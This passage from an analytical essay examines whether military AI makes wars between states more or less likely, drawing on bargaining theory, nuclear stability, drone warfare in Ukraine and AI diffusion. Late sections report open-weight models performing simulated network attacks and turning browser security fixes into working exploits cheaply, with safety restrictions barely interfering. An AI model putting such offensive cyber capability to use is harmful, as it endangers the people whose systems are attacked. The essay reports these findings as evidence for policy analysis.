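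Machines also cost money. The Predator cost a little over $4 million, compared with $17 million for a comparable crewed aircraft, but the drone that Iran shot down cost far more than either. The manufacturer of the Valkyrie, a newer uncrewed aircraft, puts its price at $2 million to $5 million. Drones need support staff and bases, although an enemy that shoots one down destroys only the aircraft. Gartzke points out that some automated forces could become too valuable to risk, like the British and German battle fleets that mostly stayed in port during the First World War. An attack with such machines would be expensive even if nobody died.

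Attacks that risk fewer soldiers may also replace larger operations instead of adding to them. Political Violence at a Glance's *How Will Trump Wage War?* reports that American drone strikes rose from around 50 under President George W. Bush to more than 500 under President Obama. It attributes the change largely to Obama's aversion to risk, as Bush was more willing to use crewed aircraft. Some of the strikes under Obama probably replaced crewed missions, and others would not have happened without drones, but the totals do not show how many there were of each. Gartzke suggests that automation may change where conflict happens more than it increases the amount of conflict. Some weaker opponents would concede rather than fight machines they could not beat, while powerful states would use force in places where they had not thought it worth risking soldiers' lives.

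In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues that drone operations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts than similar crewed operations. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he also thinks drones lead states to use force in more situations. Whether wars become more common depends on the sizes of these two effects. If drones tripled the number of clashes but halved the chance that each would become a war, wars would be 50% more common. If they cut that chance to a quarter, wars would be 25% less common. Hypothetical scenarios cannot establish these numbers for real crises, and Lin-Greenberg regards the effect of greater autonomy as an open question.

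## The case that AI will leave states better informed or more cautious

AI could also make wars less likely. Governments might use it to judge their rivals' strength more accurately, and leaders who distrust untested systems might hesitate to start a war that depends on them. Between nuclear-armed states, fear of retaliation might prevent war no matter how much AI changes their conventional forces.

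### Better intelligence about rivals

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers expect only one geopolitical use of AI, information gathering, to reduce tension. It could reduce uncertainty and help states check each other's claims about their capabilities. The finding comes from a survey in which Favaro, Renic and Kühn (*Negative Multiplicity*, 2022) asked 30 experts how twelve emerging military technologies, four of them uses of AI, would develop in the United States, Russia and China by 2040. The experts answered 54 questions about each technology's effects on arms races, crisis stability and humanitarian principles.

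The experts favoured using AI for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (C4ISR). They expected this to calm arms races and crises by giving governments a clearer picture of events, but also to weaken humanitarian principles. None of the other eleven technologies had a positive score for arms races. The experts expected AI in weapons, cyber operations and information warfare to do harm in all three areas.

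"Information gathering" is a loose name for C4ISR, which also includes the systems that carry a commander's orders. The questions about stability covered only the United States' nuclear rivalries with Russia and China. The experts answered before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so they had not seen how either side would use AI in that war. The survey shows that specialists find the argument for better intelligence plausible, but it doesn't test whether better intelligence prevents wars.

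In the earlier example of the secret planning system, A put its chance of winning at 75% and B put its own at 60%, which left no room for a deal. If B had used AI to discover the system, it would have lowered its estimate to 45%, opening a range of possible deals 10 points wide. If A had instead used AI to find another flaw in B's forces, worth 10 points, A's estimate would have risen to 85% while B's stayed at 60%, and the two sides would have gone from 5 points short of a deal to 15. Intelligence therefore brings the two estimates closer together when it uncovers something the rival already knows, but it can drive them further apart when it uncovers something the rival doesn't know about itself.

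The history of cannon gives the argument some support. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) describes a study by Tchaouchev of how knowledge of gunpowder artillery spread in the fifteenth century. At first, uncertainty about how well cannon worked led to more conflict. Later, demonstrations in battle led states to similar beliefs about cannon, and conflict declined. The same could happen with AI, though software changes so quickly that rivals may learn less about the next war from each demonstration.

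AI could also help governments interpret what they already know. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI forecasts may become cheaper and more accurate than human ones and could give leaders nonpartisan advice in a crisis. This would help most when governments disagree about how a war would go because war is complicated, which Fearon suspected was a more common problem than secret information. Two governments that gave the same facts to equally good forecasting systems should get similar odds, though the odds would still differ if each government added its own secrets.

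*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that deepfakes and other synthetic media will make it harder for great powers to verify events and work out who was responsible. The paper describes the size of this effect as uncertain, partly because AI verification tools may keep pace with the fakes.

### The danger of learning one's own strength

States also try to gauge their own strength by holding secret exercises, testing weapons and watching how their equipment performs in proxy wars. According to Gibilisco and colleagues, one purpose of Russia's 1999 Zapad exercises was to assess how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be. AI could make this kind of learning easier, for instance by simulating battles or finding faults in a state's own networks. The model in *Learning When to Fight*, by three researchers at the California Institute of Technology, shows why easier learning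 might not bring peace, although the model is not about AI.

Suppose A will make B a single offer over a prize worth 100, and war costs each side 15. Neither knows B's chance of winning, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 30% and 70%. Before the offer, B can pay to find out its exact chance, and A cannot see whether it has.

If B never investigates, it expects 35 from a war, which is its average 50% chance of winning minus its losses from fighting. A therefore offers 35, and B accepts. But this offer gives B the strongest reason to investigate, because B is indifferent between accepting and fighting. Any good news about its strength would lead it to fight. The information is worth 5 to B on average, and B will forgo it only if getting it would use up more than that.

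If the information is very cheap, B always buys it. A expects this and raises its offer to 45, so that B will accept unless it discovers that its chance of winning is above 60%. That happens a quarter of the time, and B then fights.

| Cost to B of learning its strength | Chance that B learns it | A's offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 45 | 25% |
| 3 | 88% | 39.5 | 34% |
| 4.9 | 80% | 35.2 | 40% |
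| 6 | 0 | 35 | 0 |

At the two middle costs, A doesn't know whether B has investigated. A therefore offers less than it would if it were sure B had, and B refuses more often when it has learned that it is strong. These extra refusals raise the risk of war by more than B's less frequent investigation lowers it. Gibilisco and colleagues find that the risk of war is highest when the cost of learning is moderate, whether uncertainty is large or small relative to the costs of war.

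If AI cut B's cost of learning from 6 to 4.9, the risk of war in this example would rise from zero to 40%. Cutting the cost to 1 would reduce the risk to 25%, but the risk would never return to zero. Two states that are equally ignorant of B's strength can agree on average odds, but they may not be able to once B can secretly learn more than A.

The danger comes from the secrecy. If an exercise revealed B's strength to both sides, A would offer exactly what B would accept and there would be no war. Announcing the exercise but hiding its results would lead A to offer 45. When learning costs 4.9, this would reduce the risk of war from 40% to 25%. But B would then investigate even at a cost of 6 to get the better offer, raising the risk of war at that cost from zero to 25%.

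Learning can also prevent a war. When uncertainty is large relative to the costs of war, A makes a low offer if it thinks B is informed. B would refuse that offer if it hadn't investigated, but accepts if it has learned that it is weak. In the model, reducing the uncertainty that both sides share never makes war more likely when the unknown is who would win, rather than what war would cost. This supports a narrower version of the case for better intelligence.

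### When leaders trust AI too much or too little

Leaders who doubt that their AI systems will work have a reason to avoid wars that depend on those systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published in the Texas National Security Review, Horowitz (2026) argues that the strength of this doubt will change over time. Horowitz, who oversaw work on emerging military capabilities at the US Department of Defense from 2022 to 2024, is mainly concerned with strategic stability, meaning that neither side feels pressure to strike first even in a crisis. He divides the adoption of a technology into three periods.

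- In the **automation bias period**, people trust the technology more than it deserves and stop looking for its mistakes.
- In the **trust gap period**, disappointment or accidents have reduced their trust while the technology has kept improving, so they trust it less than it deserves.
- In the **calibrated period**, experience has brought expectations into line with performance.

In 2003, operators of American Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft after relying on a system that misidentified the planes. Horowitz also cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

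His historical example of a trust gap comes from the American Civil War. Repeating and breech-loading rifles were mature technology when the war began, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew, a choice that probably made the army less effective. More recently, a survey found that soldiers calling for air support preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone with the same capabilities.

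Horowitz offers these periods as a simplified model, and some technologies skip the early excitement. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it, so training could reduce automation bias even in the first period. An early accident could turn an armed force against AI as a whole.

Distrust of AI may not keep the peace, because a period of overconfidence comes first. Horowitz considers that period the most dangerous. Armed forces might rely too heavily on algorithms to warn of a nuclear attack, or take more chances in a crisis because they think AI surveillance has given them an advantage. Distrust could also be dangerous if AI were able to recognize a false warning of a missile attack, because officers who ignored the AI would be more likely to make a fatal mistake. But he thinks a little too much doubt about such a system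 could be a useful safeguard.

He also sees reasons for caution from the start. Armed forces test their equipment strictly, and AI is hard to validate, which is one of the main obstacles to its adoption in the American military. Leaders also want to keep control over whether a conflict escalates. These reasons may be weaker in autocracies, whose rulers often distrust their own soldiers. A ruler who fears a coup might prefer machines that a few loyalists can operate from a central command post.

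Caution about using AI also doesn't necessarily make a government cautious about going to war, because a government that distrusts AI may discount its rival's systems as well as its own. Suppose AI really raises state A's chance of beating state B from 50% to 70%, and each side loses 15 by going to war.

| How the two sides judge A's AI | A's estimate that A wins | B's estimate that B wins | Left over for a deal |
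|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge it correctly | 70% | 30% | 30 |
| Both ignore it | 50% | 50% | 30 |
| Only A ignores it | 50% | 30% | 50 |
| Only B ignores it | 70% | 50% | 10 |
| A thinks it adds 40 points, B ignores it | 90% | 50% | −10 |

A deal is easier to reach if A distrusts its own AI systems, but harder if B distrusts them. In the last row, one government is in the automation bias period and its rival is in the trust gap period. This could easily happen if one army had bought AI systems but never used them in combat, while the other had used some and seen them fail.

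### Nuclear retaliation

A state has a second-strike capability if it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When both sides have one, even a small risk of escalation can outweigh any disagreement about who would win a conventional war. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and a conventional war would do 15 worth of damage to each. If war also carries a 2% chance of a nuclear exchange that would do 2,000 worth of damage to each, the expected damage rises to 55 each. Even if both were certain of winning, each would accept 45 rather than fight, and dividing the prize that way would leave 10 over. AI could therefore make both states badly misjudge their chances of winning without causing a war.

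This protection depends on both governments taking the risk of escalation seriously, which they may not do in a limited conflict. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and fought a war in 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial calling for new restraints, India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during that war.

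Horowitz expects countries that are confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI, because they have little to gain from a system that is faster but less reliable. American policy fits this prediction. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. When the B-21 bomber was in development, the general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear forces said he wanted it to have a crew.

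Countries that fear losing their weapons in a first strike have more reason to automate. Most accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system suggest that it would transfer launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Russia has since described an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle called Poseidon, although outsiders disagree about how close it is to deployment. Horowitz suggests, as a prediction to be tested against later evidence, that North Korea and Pakistan may also find automation tempting.

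Automation poses a different risk from misjudging who would win. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who trusted the machine more might have passed the warning on. AI warning systems would have to be trained mostly on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones, and an enemy might deceive them. If they worked, however, they could detect a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think.

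AI may also threaten the weapons that make retaliation possible. Submarines and mobile missile launchers survive by hiding and moving. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI can now combine data from drones, satellites, hacked phones and other sources to track and destroy them. He compares this to car insurers' phone apps, which record where and how a customer drives and can detect from the pattern whether a teenager is driving.

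Horowitz takes the threat seriously but doubts that AI alone would let an attacker find and destroy a rival's missile launchers and submarines. Drones could follow launchers on land, but the attacker would have to find all of them at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Sensors in narrow seas, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines, but monitoring even known chokepoints would take a very large number of sensors. Underwater drones have limited power and cannot easily communicate, so progress would depend on batteries and electronics as well as algorithms.

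The attacker must also succeed almost every time. Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the results are independent, the attacker has only a 36% chance of destroying all 20. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99%, the chance of destroying all 20 rises to 82%. A shared weakness, such as a control network that the attacker can breach, could make the results far from independent and improve the attacker's odds.

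As Mueller warned, fear of such an attack could be dangerous even if no one could carry it out. A government that feared for its submarines might prepare to launch its missiles on the first warning, or give junior commanders the authority to fire. These changes would make war by mistake more likely and add to the pressure to strike first. But Horowitz notes that uncrewed aircraft or submarines that could stay out for months might make a small nuclear arsenal harder to destroy.

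### Confidence-building measures

If ignorance causes wars, governments could try telling each other more. Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to reduce the risk of a war neither wants, usually with less formality than an arms control treaty. Horowitz lists four common kinds:

- sharing information and keeping lines of communication open
- allowing inspections and observers
- agreeing on rules for military operations
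- limiting the readiness or operations of armed forces

The US State Department published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which appeared in spring 2026, reports that sixty countries have endorsed it. The declaration sets out shared norms for responsible behaviour. These may discourage reckless uses of AI, but a government can't learn from them how strong its rivals are.

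In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi also agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association considers keeping a human involved necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold anyone accountable. It wants the nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and to discuss automatic barriers that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation.

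Horowitz also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under that earlier agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union shared information and notified each other about naval movements so that encounters between their ships would not escalate through misunderstanding. Horowitz thinks it mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Under the new agreement, countries would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and could notify each other to stop accidents from escalating. If a drone strays across a border, for example, its owner may struggle to prove that the software made a mistake, and a rival cannot see how much of the drone's behaviour was autonomous. Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime.

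This proposal would make accidents less dangerous, but it would do little to settle disagreements over who would win a war. A government that learned why a drone had crossed its border would still not know how well a thousand such drones would fight. Inspections, observers and joint tests could provide better evidence, but they would require states to reveal much more.

Governments may be unable to provide some of this information even if they want to. Participants in the workshop behind *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) warned of a gap in knowledge between technologists and policymakers. Officials who don't know what AI capabilities exist in their own country will struggle to reassure another country about them. The proceedings also note that states are often reluctant to limit their technical capabilities, especially when competition is intense and the technology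 is new.

Confidence-building measures have a more basic limit, which is that revealing a capability can destroy its value. States hide many cyberweapons for this reason. Suppose A has a 65% chance of beating B because it has secretly found a flaw in B's networks, while B thinks the odds are even. Each side would lose the equivalent of 15% of the disputed prize by fighting, so B expects a net 35% from war and will concede up to 65% to avoid it. If A disclosed the flaw, B would repair it and the odds would become even. B would concede no more than before, and A would have lost its advantage in a war. Confidence-building measures are therefore least likely to cover the capabilities that rivals find hardest to judge.

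Even sharing advice on safety can help a rival, because a more reliable AI weapon is usually a more effective one. The locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons make an arsenal safer without making it more powerful, and Horowitz would like to find an equivalent for AI. He concedes that nobody yet knows how it would work.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers hardware-based assurances between states. In one version, states would guarantee that their AI development would not significantly change the balance of power between them. A less demanding version would allow the balance to change, but would not allow any state's AI development to undermine another's nuclear deterrent. This version would preserve the threat of retaliation even if governments continued to misjudge each other's conventional strength.

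## How far AI has shifted military power between states

An agreement to keep AI from upsetting the balance of power would be of little use if governments could not tell how far AI had already shifted it. Arguments about the risk of war also depend on which states are gaining strength and how quickly. Some researchers expect AI to favour the states with the most money and computing power, because the best models are expensive to develop. Others expect it to spread cheaply, as software often does, and to narrow the gap in military power between weaker and stronger states.

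### How easily rivals can copy military AI

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that AI could shift the balance of power or leave it unchanged. He describes AI as an enabling technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. It can steer vehicles, interpret drone footage or help a commander coordinate many units, so its effect on military power depends on how armed forces use it.

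In his theory, a new way of fighting spreads quickly if it is cheap and armies can adopt it without much reorganization. It also spreads faster if companies have commercial reasons to develop the technology. Railways could move armies, and merchants also wanted them for freight, so many countries built them and none kept a lasting lead. Stealth aircraft have no civilian use and have been unusually hard to copy. AI has features of both. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, but running it takes far less.

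If commercial AI can do most of what armies need, many countries could stay close behind the leaders. Their systems would be of similar quality, and countries might compete by building more of them. But some of the most valuable military software, such as a program that coordinates a whole battle, may have no civilian counterpart. If so, or if training remains too expensive for most countries, the leading powers would widen their lead over everyone else, although one of them might still overtake another.

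Having a technology does not guarantee that a military will use it well. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first valued its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned carriers into floating airfields. In 1940 France and Britain had tanks, radios and aircraft, as Germany did, but Germany combined them better. Horowitz thinks the strongest military power is most at risk of failing to adapt, because success gives it little reason to change. He cites the US Navy's decision to buy a drone to refuel crewed aircraft instead of developing a stealthy armed one.

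### The comparison with electricity

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) doubt that AI will even out military power between states, even if civilian companies develop most of it. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology and use electricity as their test case. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings most of its benefits only after people adapt other technologies to it.

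Electricity strengthened armed forces through many separate improvements, including searchlights, radio and the electric firing of naval guns. It also helped factories mass-produce weapons. Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later it was building 30,000 a year. But these benefits took decades to arrive. Factories began using dynamos in the 1870s, but American manufacturers did not get the full gains until the 1920s, after they had redesigned their plants around individual electric motors. The US Navy took about 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

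People at the time were also bad at predicting which military uses of electricity would matter. Popular writers expected electric death rays. Bradley Fiske, an American officer who did much to electrify the navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military usefulness. A government could have known exactly how much electrical equipment its rival owned and still misjudged how much that equipment would help in a war. Fearon attributed this kind of error to complexity, and inspections would not have corrected it.

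Ding and Dafoe mainly predict that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Before the First World War, the Russian military trained electrical scientists, paid for research and bought more electrical technology than anyone else in the country. It pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904. But Russia had few skilled electricians and relied on foreign companies for critical parts, which it could not replace when the war cut off imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the expertise to encrypt their messages, so the Germans learned their marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

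Russia's economy was generally less developed than Britain's, which might explain the failure without any special role for electricity. To check this, Ding and Dafoe compare the two countries' submarines, which required a much narrower set of skills. Russia came closer to matching Britain in submarines, with 18 before the war and some designs as good as any abroad. The comparison supports their case, but it covers only two countries and one general-purpose technology, and reliance on German engines hampered the Russian submarines.

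If AI follows the timetable of electricity, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s, about four decades after the current wave of progress began in the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe concede that countries may now adopt new technologies faster. An army can also install a better model on a drone that already carries a suitable chip, whereas factory owners had to rebuild their plants for electricity. Retraining officers and changing how an army fights could still take many years, so a delay until the 2050s is more plausible for whole armies than for particular weapons.

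### Why armies may struggle to use AI

Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) gives a reason to expect less from military AI than from commercial AI. He describes current AI as automated prediction, which means filling in missing information such as tomorrow's weather or the identity of an object in a photograph. Prediction is useful only with good data and clear judgement about what to do with the result. For example, a forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet. Companies have succeeded with AI mostly where data are plentiful and people agree about the goal.

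Lindsay considers eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell identified as favourable to machine learning, such as large data sets, clear feedback and a problem that does not change quickly. He finds nearly all of them hard to meet in combat. If AI speeds up fighting, the problems it has to solve will change even faster. An enemy will also try to corrupt the data or fight in ways that are new to the system. He therefore expects AI to work best in logistics, administration, medicine and intelligence analysis, where military work resembles civilian work, and to make armed forces depend more on skilled people.

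Lindsay also uses the bargaining theory of war to support his case. If wars happen because at least one side has misjudged the balance of power, they tend to break out in situations that are hard to predict, which are bad conditions for AI because it relies on prediction. This argument applies less to wars caused by commitment problems.

Lindsay's view of what AI can do is partly out of date. One of the eight conditions is that a task should not need long chains of reasoning, but AI models can now carry out long cyberattacks on their own, at least in simulated networks. However, those simulations have no human defenders responding to the attack, so they leave out the part of war that he considers hardest for AI.

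In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before the one short war in which it had to work. He added that engineers normally make military software reliable by repairing it in the field. The armies in Ukraine have had years to make such repairs, but the United States and China would enter a war with each other without having had that chance.

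### The drone war in Ukraine

AI is most useful to a drone when jamming cuts its link to the pilot. An onboard program can then recognize the target and steer the last stretch alone. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports that AI can also help drones and missiles navigate without satellite signals, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

Military AI can run on modest hardware. Gupta and Reddie (2026) report in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models behind chatbots. These models run on chips with roughly a fourteenth of the power of the Nvidia H200, a data centre chip. Russia's Lancet attack drones have used chips from the same Nvidia family as Ukraine's to recognize targets, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. The paper also reports that Ukraine's Avengers system,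 which scans drone footage, flagged about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024. Neither side has fielded fully autonomous swarms.

Figures for the drone war as a whole are much larger, though most come from one side or from commentators.

- StrategyPage's *Record Ukrainian Drone Attacks In June* (2026) puts the number of Russian targets hit that month at more than 200,000, and the number of soldiers killed or wounded at nearly 30,000.
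- Ukraine was sending more than 300 long-range drones a day against targets in Russia in August, and President Zelensky wanted to raise this to 1,000, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.
- Ukraine was shooting down 55% of Russia's jet-powered drones by September, as Zoria (2026), in *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, reports. Zelensky said that Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on more of them.

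The June figures amount to about one casualty for every seven targets, so most hits cannot have killed or wounded anyone. They also leave out the drones that missed. More importantly, none of these numbers separates drones that use AI from those a person steers all the way to the target. They show that cheap uncrewed weapons have become central to the war, but not how much AI has added.

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has won the war with drones, largely because both have them and both adapt. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia launched more conventional and jet-powered drones in 2026 and Ukraine developed interceptor drones to stop them. Ukraine also jams Russian guided bombs, but Militarnyi reports that the bombs became more accurate anyway, which researchers attribute to modernized satellite technology (*Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More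 Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*, 2026).

Mass production can offset a better defence. Suppose Ukraine used to shoot down 40 of every 100 jet drones and now shoots down 55, so that 45 get through instead of 60. Russia could get 60 through again by launching a third more drones. A technical advance therefore turns into a contest over production, which neither side can easily win if both have factories and foreign suppliers.

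Drones may also favour defenders. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out that cheap drones and constant surveillance have made massed armoured attacks end in ruinous losses. Horowitz describes a similar effect with the machine gun, which helped attackers when only they had it but contributed to the stalemate of the First World War once both sides had it, along with barbed wire. If AI-guided drones work the same way, they could make conquest harder without shortening wars.

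### Wars as testing grounds

The war in Ukraine has shortened the development of new drone systems from years to months, and the weapons and lessons it produced have spread to other countries. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons, develop weapons together and help each other avoid sanctions. Russia uses Iranian Shahed designs in Ukraine, and lessons from the war have been used in weapons that later reached Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen. North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that builds Shahed-type drones.

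This supports the expectation that military AI will spread, but the states involved do not benefit equally. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Russia therefore depends on foreign industry again, as it did for electricity in 1914, though its supplier is now a partner rather than an enemy. Ding and Dafoe's theory would predict that China gains the most from the network, because it has the industry to apply the lessons widely.

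The paper also cites a 2026 RAND assessment, which suggests that as uncrewed systems become cheaper and better, fielding them in large numbers may become more cost-effective. That would favour industrial powers, because a small country can copy a drone's software much more easily than the factories needed to mass-produce drones. RAND still expects sophisticated weapons to remain important.

Wars often spread human skill rather than AI. People linked to Mexican drug cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to fly drones. But the cartels' drone attacks had multiplied before those reports appeared, from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023.

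Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang consider it almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes a war between great powers more likely. The effect could be small if the weapons favour defence, or if governments are merely modernizing their forces as they would have anyway.

### The United States, China and NATO

The United States and China are far ahead of other countries in the most expensive kind of AI. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. In 2024 the United States produced 40 notable AI models, China 15 and Europe three. Segal thinks the two countries' lead over the rest could grow if models keep requiring huge amounts of energy, chips and money, or if AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

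The American lead in chips does not prevent China from building military AI for narrow tasks. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a data set of Chinese origin for training a model to identify the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Such a model needs far less computing power than a leading chatbot. The lead in chips may also shrink, since the US government allowed Nvidia in December 2025 to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

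The Chinese and American governments both depend on companies for AI. China's policy of military-civil fusion speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to its armed forces. In the United States, the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk even while American forces were using its model Claude to support operations in Iran.

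Most other NATO members cannot compete in chips or leading models, but they have a strong reason to adopt military AI. Horowitz notes that rich countries with small populations, such as Canada and many in Europe, often struggle to recruit soldiers and want machines to do more of the work. France's 2017 defence review called AI critical to keeping its forces superior. Kryzhanivska urges NATO countries to study how quickly both sides in Ukraine are improving their defences against drones.

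Chips, models and policy documents are at best indirect evidence of military strength. Security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. A country with a fifth of another's computing power could still have the more effective army if it used that power better.

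### The gap between closed and open models

Poorer states can download open-weight general-purpose models, which anyone may run and modify, instead of developing their own. The strongest closed models are available only through the companies that control them, so the time open models take to catch up is a rough measure of how long an advantage in this kind of AI lasts. The research group Epoch AI tracks this lag in *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026.

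| Who measured it | Abilities | Period | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show a steady trend. AISI found that the gap in cyber abilities had narrowed by mid-2026, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the wide end of AISI's range. This difference may not mean that the gap has grown again, because the two groups used different tests and Epoch AI tested a newer open model.

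In AISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. One long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, compared with $85 for the closed models. Safety restrictions barely interfered with the tests.

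Open models can already do work of military interest. The makers of the Firefox browser publish security fixes before users receive them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that an open model had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Almost any government could afford that. Breaking into a defended military network would also take intelligence about the target, which does not come with the model.

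A state can be fewer months behind the leader than before and still be further behind in ability. If an ability doubles every year, a state six months behind has 71% of the leader's ability. If it doubles every four months, a state four months behind has only 50%. This matters because AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it does not know how soon open models will match them.

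A government that works with the top companies may also have a longer lead than these tests suggest, because those companies have unreleased models like the ones that found the encryption flaws. A six-month lead could decide a short cyber campaign but would matter less in a war lasting years, unless the leading state used it to do damage that its rival could not repair.

### Which states are moving towards parity

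Reed expects the most uncertainty between near-equals, so AI's effect on uncertainty depends on which states it brings closer in strength. In a hypothetical case, a leading power has a strength of 100, its main rival 80, and a small state 20. As in the earlier example, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength.

| What AI does | Leader beats rival | Leader beats small state | Rival beats small state |
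|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 83% | 80% |
| Adds 30 to every state | 54% | 72% | 69% |
| Adds 50% to the leader, 40% to the rival and 5% to the small state | 57% | 88% | 84% |
| Adds 10% to the leader, 50% to the rival and nothing to the small state | 48% | 85% | 86% |

Cheap AI, in the second row, helps the small state most but leaves it far weaker than either power. Expensive AI, in the third row, widens every gap. In the last row, the leader adopts AI badly and its rival adopts it well, so the rival edges ahead. Between states already close in strength, skill in using AI can matter more than access to it.

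The evidence from late 2026 gives a mixed picture of real pairs.

| Pair | Towards parity | Away from parity |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Chinese open models are only months behind | The United States has about five times as much AI computing power |
| Russia and Ukraine | Small models and cheap drones help Ukraine offset Russia's greater resources | Russia can draw on Chinese electronics and North Korean labour |
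| Iran or North Korea and stronger opponents | Designs and lessons from Ukraine | The most advanced models and the chips to train them |
| The two leading AI powers and middle powers | Open models and commercial hardware | Computing power, investment and large-scale production |

Ukraine is the clearest case of movement towards parity, although the contribution of drones is clearer than that of AI. It is a poor test of Reed's argument because most of the change happened after the war had begun. The argument would be most worrying for the United States and China, which are already close enough in military power for a modest shift to matter. But the evidence does not show whether AI is narrowing or widening the gap between them. Reed's argument implies that uncertainty and the risk of conflict will rise if China is catching up, and fall if the American lead in computing power becomes a clear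 military advantage that China recognizes.

Governments may also misjudge which way power is shifting. Horowitz expects them to assume the worst about rivals' AI because they cannot watch its progress the way they can watch an aircraft carrier being built. A government that assumes the worst about its rival's future strength has more reason to attack early, whereas pessimism about present strength makes a deal easier, as in the earlier examples.

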